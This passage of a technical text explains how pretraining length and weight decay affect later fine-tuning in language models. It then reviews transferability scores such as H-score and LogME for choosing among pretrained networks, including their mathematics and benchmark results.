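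Weight decay can have a similar effect. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) varied it while pretraining models with up to 4 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks. For a model with a billion parameters, a weight decay of 0.6 gave the lowest pretraining loss, but 1.0 gave the best results after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. With seven times as much pretraining, the best values were 0.1 for pretraining loss and 0.3 for fine-tuning. For the 4-billion-parameter model, 1.0 was best on both measures, so the evidence for a conflict comes only from smaller models.

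### Longer runs in larger models

Nobody has shown at what point overtraining would begin in a much larger model, but Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) estimated something close to it in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* They trained models of 5 to 314 million parameters on eight languages in rotation, and after each round tested how fast a copy could learn Vietnamese. All the models eventually learned more slowly, the smallest almost at once and one with 83 million parameters after about 280 billion tokens.

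The amount of text needed to reach this point grew more slowly than model size. Extending this trend to larger models gives about 1.8 trillion tokens for a billion parameters and 9 trillion for 7 billion. Both figures are compatible with the results for OLMo-1B, which dropped beyond 2.5 trillion tokens, and for 7-billion-parameter models, which had not dropped by 3 trillion. But the extrapolation covers a twentyfold increase in size, and a model that learns a new language more slowly has not necessarily lost old abilities.

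Well below such limits, more pretraining helps. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) trained checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B to look more and more steps ahead in a reasoning task. The checkpoint pretrained on 210 billion tokens reached 24 steps with about a ninth of the compute that the one pretrained on 2.1 billion needed.

A much larger run also kept producing better starting points for fine-tuning to the end. *No Second Run* (2026) describes the pretraining of a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which uses only about 3 billion parameters for any one token, on 11.8 trillion tokens. The developers lightly fine-tuned each of 23 checkpoints on math, science, code and instructions. Between 8.1 and 11.5 trillion tokens, the base score hardly moved (64.6 to 65.2), but the score after fine-tuning rose from 70.5 to 72.9. This is the reverse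 of the pattern in image networks, where downstream accuracy leveled off while source accuracy kept rising.

The rank correlation between base and fine-tuned scores was 0.80 among the 13 earlier checkpoints and 0.44 among the 10 later ones. The developers fine-tuned each checkpoint only once, so small differences between neighboring checkpoints may be noise. Their benchmarks also mostly tested what the fine-tuning had taught, and on such benchmarks Springer and colleagues also often found no harm from long pretraining.

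Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, found sudden changes in the behavior of the OLMo 3 family of models during pretraining. One of their tests gives a model a series of arithmetic questions whose answers happen to be 1, 2, 3 and so on, then asks a question that breaks the pattern. The 32-billion-parameter model answered the last question correctly 81% of the time after 2.17 trillion tokens, never after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% of the time after 2.21 trillion.

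Wen and colleagues used these tests to pick a strong checkpoint at 4.5 trillion tokens and a weak one at 4.9 trillion. After fine-tuning on math, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the later one scored 29.8%. The earlier checkpoint also generalized better than the final one. The ability to generalize rose and fell during pretraining, unlike the steady decline that Springer and colleagues describe. Scores on ten ordinary benchmarks were stable throughout pretraining, so they would have given no reason to prefer the earlier checkpoint.

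## Scores for choosing a pretrained model without fine-tuning it

The developers of the 30-billion-parameter model compared their 23 checkpoints by fine-tuning each one. That usually takes too much computing for someone choosing among public networks. *LogME* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports that fine-tuning one ResNet-50 on aircraft photographs took about 45 hours, including the search for good training settings, while running the photographs through the frozen network took 37 seconds.

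A *transferability score* is a number computed from a pretrained model's activations on some labeled downstream examples, together with their labels. One scores every candidate model and fine-tunes only those with the highest scores. The best-known scores are closely related to feature quality, but tests of how well they rank models have given contradictory results, and simple baselines often do better.

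### H-score

The *H-score*, which Bao and colleagues introduced in 2019, needs only the frozen activations of $n$ downstream examples and their labels. Let $\Sigma_f$ be the covariance of the activations. Now replace each example's activations with the average for its class, and let $\Sigma_z$ be the covariance of the result. Then

$$H = \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_f^{-1}\,\Sigma_z\big).$$

For a network with one activation, this is the variance between classes divided by the total variance. With many activations, the inverse also ensures that two activations carrying the same information count only once.

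The formula is a version of feature quality. Subtracting the mean removes the constant feature, and the eigenvectors of $\Sigma_f$ give the remaining features $e_j$, with eigenvalues $\rho_j$. In these directions, $\Sigma_f$ has the $\rho_j$ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The matching diagonal entry of $\Sigma_z$ is $\rho_j$ times the variance of the class averages of $e_j$. That variance is $\langle e_j|P\,e_j\rangle$, because averaging a function within each class is the same as projecting it onto the target space. The eigenvalues cancel:

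$$H = \sum_{j=1}^{p}\frac{1}{\rho_j}\,\rho_j\,\langle e_j|P\,e_j\rangle = \sum_{j=1}^{p}\langle e_j|P\,e_j\rangle .$$

$\Pi^*(k)$ adds up the same overlaps for only the $k$ strongest features. The H-score includes all the features, so it equals $C-1$ times the quality of the full set of centered features, where $C-1$ is the number of target dimensions left after removing the constant. Including the constant gives $\Pi^*(p) = (1+H)/C$. The network that only distinguishes animals from vehicles has $H = 1$ on the four-class task, so $\Pi^*(p) = 2/4$, the same value as before.

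Because the eigenvalues cancel, the H-score does not depend on how strong each feature is. Networks A and B from the earlier example both get the maximum score of 1, although B's error with ten labels was about nine times A's. The score therefore describes what a linear head could do with unlimited labels. *PACTran* (2022) adds that the H-score is optimal only for heads trained on squared error, which people rarely use for classification.

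The H-score also has the small-sample problem of $\Pi^*$. If a network has at least $n-1$ independent activations, $H$ equals $C-1$ however bad the features are. On the tomato grower's 500 photographs, networks with 512 or more activations would normally all get the same score. In *Newer is not always better*, Ibrahim, Ponomareva and Mazumder (2021) generated artificial data with 1,000 activations and ten classes and found that the H-score from a small sample could be about 75 times its value on a million examples.

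Their remedy is to pull the covariance towards a multiple of the identity matrix. With a shrinkage weight $s$ between 0 and 1 and an average eigenvalue $\bar\rho$, they replace $\Sigma_f$ by $(1-s)\Sigma_f + s\bar\rho I$ and $\Sigma_z$ by $(1-s)\Sigma_z$. Ibrahim and colleagues present this as a better way to estimate the covariance, but it also brings the eigenvalues back:

$$H_s = \sum_j \frac{\rho_j}{\rho_j+\kappa_s}\,\langle e_j|P\,e_j\rangle, \qquad \kappa_s = \frac{s\,\bar\rho}{1-s}.$$

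The new factor has the same form as the fraction of each coefficient that ridge regression learns. For networks A and B, setting $s = 0.1$ gives $\kappa_s = 0.03$, and their scores become 0.85 and 0.16.

Researchers compared the original H-score and a shrunken version with the accuracy of new heads trained on nine frozen ImageNet networks, using 50 images per class from CIFAR-100. The Pearson correlation between score and accuracy (1 for a perfect straight-line relationship) was −0.19 for the original H-score and 0.02 for the shrunken one. The shrunken score's correlation rose to 0.86 only when they also projected every network's activations onto 128 random directions, because differences in network width, from 1,024 to 4,096, had made the scores incomparable.

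### LogME

You et al. score a network by how probable the labels are given its features. They assume that each label is a weighted sum of activations plus Gaussian noise of variance $1/\beta$, and that the weights come from a Gaussian with variance $1/\alpha$. Averaging the probability of the labels over all possible weights gives the *evidence*, which is less prone to reward overfitting than the fit of a single trained head because the average includes weights that fit badly.

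Let $F$ be the table of activations, with one column per example, and $y$ the list of labels for one class, 1 for members and 0 for the rest. With $A = \alpha I+\beta FF^T$ and $m = \beta A^{-1}Fy$, the logarithm of the evidence is

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac n2\log\beta + \tfrac p2\log\alpha - \tfrac n2\log 2\pi - \tfrac\beta2\|F^Tm-y\|^2 - \tfrac\alpha2\|m\|^2 - \tfrac12\log\det A .$$

Here $m$ is the ridge regression solution with penalty $\alpha/\beta$. The squared terms penalize a poor fit and large weights, and the determinant penalizes features that could fit many other sets of labels equally well.

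The computation goes as follows:

1. Run the examples through the network and find the eigenvalues $\sigma_j$ of $FF^T$.
2. For each class, start with $\alpha = \beta = 1$ and compute $m$ and $\gamma = \sum_j \beta\sigma_j/(\alpha+\beta\sigma_j)$, which counts roughly how many features the regression uses.
3. Set $\alpha = \gamma/\|m\|^2$ and $\beta = (n-\gamma)/\|F^Tm-y\|^2$, and repeat until they settle, which usually takes no more than three rounds.
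4. Divide $\mathcal{L}$ by $n$ and average over the classes.

LogME is the logarithm of the maximum evidence. It is high when the features fit the labels closely without large weights. Unlike the H-score, it depends on feature strength, and it also works for regression tasks.

LEEP keeps the network's original classifier, tabulates how often each source class occurs with each downstream label, and measures how well that table predicts the labels. LEEP can't be used on a network without a classifier, so a variant called NLEEP replaces the source classes with clusters of activations. GBC models each downstream class as a Gaussian and measures how much the classes overlap.

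*RankMe* (2022) scores a network by the effective rank of its outputs on its own pretraining images and predicts better transfer from a higher rank. The score uses no labels or downstream data, so it is the same for every downstream task. It can help someone tune pretraining, but it can't be used to match a network to a task.

### Ranking three networks

Suppose three networks each have three centered features with eigenvalues 1, 0.1 and 0.01, and the task has two balanced classes labeled +1 and −1. For simplicity, assume the sample reproduces the overlaps exactly. The fine-tuned accuracies are invented.

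| Network | Squared overlaps, strongest feature first | H-score | LogME, 10 examples | LogME, 100 examples | Fine-tuned accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.60, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.70 | −1.15 | −0.89 | 88% |
| E | 0.05, 0.15, 0.60 | 0.80 | −1.42 | −0.73 | 90% |
| G | 0.25, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.45 | −1.38 | −1.19 | 93% |

A network with useless features would get a LogME of −1.42. With ten examples, E scores no higher than that because its best feature is too weak for the regression to learn. With 100 examples, the regression can use that feature, and E's LogME rises above D's. The H-score ranks E above D regardless of sample size.

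Network G is like a masked autoencoder in that its frozen features look poor, but it has the highest accuracy after fine-tuning. With 100 examples, both scores rank the networks E, D, G, but the true order is G, E, D.

The usual measure of agreement is *Kendall's τ*. It takes every pair of models, subtracts the number of pairs in the wrong order from the number in the right order, and divides by the total. Here only the pair of E and D is in the right order, so $\tau = (1-2)/3 = -0.33$. A weighted version counts errors about the best models more heavily. If a pair with true ranks $r$ and $s$ has weight $1/r+1/s$, the result is

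$$\tau_w = \frac{0.83-1.50-1.33}{0.83+1.50+1.33} = -0.55 .$$

A third measure, relative top-1 accuracy, divides the accuracy of the chosen model by that of the best one. Choosing E gives $90/93 = 0.97$, which makes the mistake look much less serious. If G had not been among the candidates, both scores would have had a $\tau$ of 1.

Kaichao You and colleagues tested LogME on ten ImageNet networks and nine image datasets. Its weighted τ was about 0.5 on the worst dataset and 0.7 or 0.8 on most. They converted a τ of 0.5 into a 75% chance of ordering two models correctly, using $(\tau+1)/2$, which is exact for the ordinary τ but not for the weighted one. In the example above, the formula gives 23%, but the true share of correctly ordered pairs is a third.

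### Baselines

A linear probe uses the same activations and labels as these scores, so a useful score should rank networks at least as well as the probe or take much less time. Bolya, Mittapalli and Hoffman (2021) compared such scores with a linear probe in *Scalable Diverse Model Selection for Accessible Transfer Learning*. They trained four architectures on each of eight datasets and fine-tuned the resulting 32 networks on six datasets. Excluding cases where the source and downstream data were the same left 168 transfers. Each method used at most 500 downstream images. The table gives each method's average Pearson correlation with fine-tuned accuracy, before and after adding the network's depth to the score.

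| Method | Correlation | With depth added |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, tested on held-out images | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Nearest neighbor in activation space | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Depth plus dataset size, without looking at any activations | 0.51 | – |
| LEEP | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| H-score | −0.05 | 0.26 |

The H-score's failure is expected when all the networks have more activations than there are images. Bolya and colleagues found that the score improved with more images or fewer activations per network. LEEP did much better on a different problem, ranking downstream tasks for a fixed network, where they found a correlation of 0.68.

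Adding network depth improved every method, presumably because deeper networks can change more during fine-tuning, which frozen features don't show. The paper's score, PARC, checks whether images with different labels also have dissimilar activations. With depth added and activations reduced to 32 dimensions, its correlation was 0.70, slightly higher than that of the probe with depth added. On a wider collection of 65 networks, including 33 downloaded from the internet, PARC and the best baselines had correlations of about 0.5.

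The probe is also fast. With depth added, it took 0.7 seconds per network on average once the activations were available, and the nearest-neighbor method took 0.04 seconds. Extracting activations usually takes much longer than either, so replacing a probe with a score saves little time.

ImageNet accuracy is another baseline, since it predicts average transfer well among networks trained the same way. *Diverse Imagenet Models Transfer Better* (2022) found that, across 40 pretrained models, ImageNet accuracy combined with a measure of feature diversity predicted transfer better than accuracy alone.

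### How the test setup decides the winner

Papers that introduce a score usually report that it beats earlier ones, and these claims conflict. To find out why, Agostinelli, Pándy and colleagues (2022) compared five scores in *How stable are Transferability Metrics evaluations?*, using about 715,000 combinations of candidate model set, downstream dataset and measure of agreement.

The first part of the study tested the scores on labeling every pixel of an image. The researchers trained one architecture on each of 17 datasets and fine-tuned each network on the other 16, mostly with 150 images. For each downstream dataset, they formed every possible set of 11 candidates and evaluated the scores with Pearson correlation, Kendall's τ, weighted τ and relative top-1 accuracy. The second part tested the scores on image classification, with 19 ImageNet architectures, nine downstream datasets and every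 possible set of 14 candidates. The table shows how often each score was best.

| Score | Choosing a source dataset (pixel labeling) | Choosing an architecture (classification) |
|---|---|---|
| LogME | 56% | 17% |
| H-score | 18% | 3% |
| GBC | 13% | 6% |
| LEEP | 9% | 1% |
| NLEEP | 4% | 73% |

Agostinelli and colleagues compared five scores in two settings, pixel labeling and classification. NLEEP was the worst score in one setting and the best in the other. Within each setting, the choice of downstream dataset affected the ranking of the scores most. When two experiments differed only in the downstream dataset, the rank correlation between their rankings averaged 0.23 for pixel labeling and 0.62 for classification. When they differed only in the candidate models, it averaged 0.60 and 0.80, respectively.

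The 715,000 experiments reuse the results of only 443 fine-tuning runs, so they provide far less independent evidence than 715,000 separate runs would. The win rates only compare the five scores with each other, so the score that wins most often could still predict transfer performance poorly.

A third test showed that a score can do well on a common type of benchmark just by tracking the number of classes. Researchers often fix one network and create many downstream tasks by drawing random subsets of classes from one dataset. Agostinelli and colleagues did this with 100 subsets of each of four datasets. Counting the classes predicted the order of the tasks with an average weighted τ of 0.87. GBC, the best-performing score, reached 0.90, and LogME got −0.78. When every subset had the same number of classes, LogME rose to 0.46 and GBC fell to 0.54.

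### Fixed rankings and narrow pools

Singh, Hess and Vanschoren (2025), in *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric*, found a similar flaw in the benchmark that most papers on these scores use. It has 11 ImageNet networks, seven of which are ResNets or DenseNets of different sizes, and the largest ones perform best on nearly every dataset. They ranked the networks in one fixed order for all datasets, starting with ResNet-152 and ending with two networks designed for phones. The table gives the weighted τ with fine-tuned accuracy.

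| Ranking | Textures | CIFAR-100 | Pets | CIFAR-10 | Aircraft | Food | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| LogME | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.57 |
| NLEEP | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.76 | −0.51 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| H-score | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.55 |

The fixed order probably reflects some knowledge of the results, since it doesn't rank networks purely by size and puts Inception v3 below the smaller ResNet-34. But it does show that a high τ on this benchmark isn't evidence that a score can match networks to tasks. When Singh, Hess and Vanschoren removed the four largest ResNets and DenseNets, every score's τ fell below 0.6 on all the datasets except Textures and Pets.

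The size of a score difference also did not indicate the size of the accuracy difference. On Pets, two models whose LogME scores differed by 0.09 could differ in accuracy by 2.5 points or by 0.5 points.

LogME can look impressive when the candidate networks differ widely. In *Analysis of Transferability Estimation Metrics for Surgical Phase Recognition*, Singh, Li and Al Khalil (2025) ranked pretrained networks for recognizing which stage of an operation a video frame shows, using 15 networks on recordings of chest operations and 12 of these on recordings of hysterectomies. LogME, averaged over the videos, had a weighted τ of 0.83 with test accuracy on both datasets. The H-score had a weighted τ of 0.37 on the chest operations and −0.20 on the hysterectomies. TransRate, a score based on the information that features share with labels, had a slightly negative weighted τ on both.

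Removing the top three networks lowered LogME's weighted τ on the chest operations from 0.83 to 0.24, and removing the bottom three as well lowered it to −0.07. On the hysterectomies, removing only the best network lowered it from 0.83 to 0.36. Weighted τ depends heavily on the top of the ranking, so part of the drop may come from the measure itself. Still, LogME was least useful in the kind of pool that remains after someone discards the obviously bad networks.

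### Small medical datasets

The scores are least stable when labels are scarce, which is when people have most reason to avoid trial and error. In *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging* (August 2026), Claßen, Sourget and colleagues tested seven scores, including H-score, LEEP, NLEEP, LogME and PARC. The candidates were ResNet-18s pretrained on ImageNet or on one of 12 medical image collections, and the downstream tasks were eight of the medical collections. They computed the scores on subsets of 5% to 75% of each training set, with five random draws per size.

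The smallest dataset has 546 breast ultrasound images, so a 5% subset has about 27. Across the five draws, LogME ranked the network pretrained on blood cells first in one and last in another. LEEP was the steadiest score on small datasets, but its ranking of one network still ranged from first to fifth.

Kendall's τ between the models' ranking by score and their ranking after fine-tuning was low for all seven scores on all eight tasks. It was low even when the scores were computed on the whole training set, and ranking the fine-tuned networks by AUC instead of accuracy did not improve it.

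Part of the problem is that the ranking the scores are supposed to predict is itself unreliable. For the breast images, the network pretrained on tissue slides ranked second by accuracy but eleventh by AUC. It tied for second with three other networks, at 85.9% on only 156 test images. For blood cells, every network had an AUC above 0.99, so AUC barely separated them. These results come from one small architecture, and LogME might do better with more varied candidates.

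Claßen and colleagues don't discuss the simple baseline of always choosing the ImageNet network, but in their results it would have been a good rule when labels were scarce. They fine-tuned on two different 5% subsets of each of the eight datasets, and the ImageNet network had the highest accuracy in 11 of these 16 comparisons.

### When a score is worth computing

Someone who can fine-tune only a few models needs a short list that contains a good one, and the order of the rest hardly matters. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Self-Supervised 3D Medical Vision Foundation Models and Transferability Estimation*, tested such short lists with 23 candidate models for three-dimensional medical scans, two of them untrained. Nine of their 14 tasks were to outline structures in the scans, and they compared several ways to choose a model on four of these nine. For each method, they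 calculated how much accuracy one would lose by fine-tuning only its top three candidates. They measured accuracy with the Dice score, the overlap between the predicted and true outlines on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Method | Kendall's τ | Dice points lost with the top three |
|---|---|---|
| InsightRank (Tang and colleagues' own score) | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| Average ranking on other tasks | 0.49 | 1.13 |
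| CC-FV, a score designed for outlining | 0.45 | 1.25 |
| GBC | −0.19 | 1.12 |
| H-score | −0.10 | 1.53 |
| LogME | −0.11 | 1.53 |
| Three random candidates | – | 1.75 |

The ranking from other tasks is a fairer version of the fixed order, because it uses no results from the task at hand. It had the highest τ, but its top three models were no better than those of GBC, which had the lowest τ. InsightRank found much better short lists. It compares candidates in pairs, using a statistic that depends on their architectures. For two transformers, the one with smaller activations ranks higher, a rule based on experiments without theoretical support.

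InsightRank also saved computing time. On the seven outlining tasks with complete records, extracting all the activations and fine-tuning three networks took 258 hours, compared with 1,820 hours to fine-tune all 23. But on five tasks that required one answer per scan, such as estimating a patient's age, InsightRank's top three never included the best network, even though Tang and colleagues had used those tasks to develop the rules. LogME, H-score, GBC and NLEEP had correlations between −0.19 and 0.11 on the same tasks.

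The scores also do not detect negative transfer. One of the untrained networks came second for estimating age from brain scans, ahead of all seven networks of the same design pretrained on the full collection of head scans. A short list should therefore include training from scratch if there is enough data.

A score is most useful for discarding bad candidates from a large and varied pool, when there are several times as many labeled examples as activations or the score is the shrunken H-score or LogME. Scores suit frozen transfer better than fine-tuning because they describe the network before its features change. Even then, a linear probe with a well-chosen penalty takes little more compute and gives an interpretable accuracy. Generalized cross-validation gives a similar estimate for squared error without holding out any examples.

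According to *ModelLens* (2026), there are tens of thousands of public models, too many to run each one even once on the downstream data, so results on earlier tasks have to narrow the choice first.

The tomato grower could start with ten or so networks that did well on other plant photographs, probe each one with cross-validation on the 500 pictures, and fine-tune the best three. It would be sensible to fine-tune a masked autoencoder too, whatever its probe result, since both probes and scores tend to underrate it.
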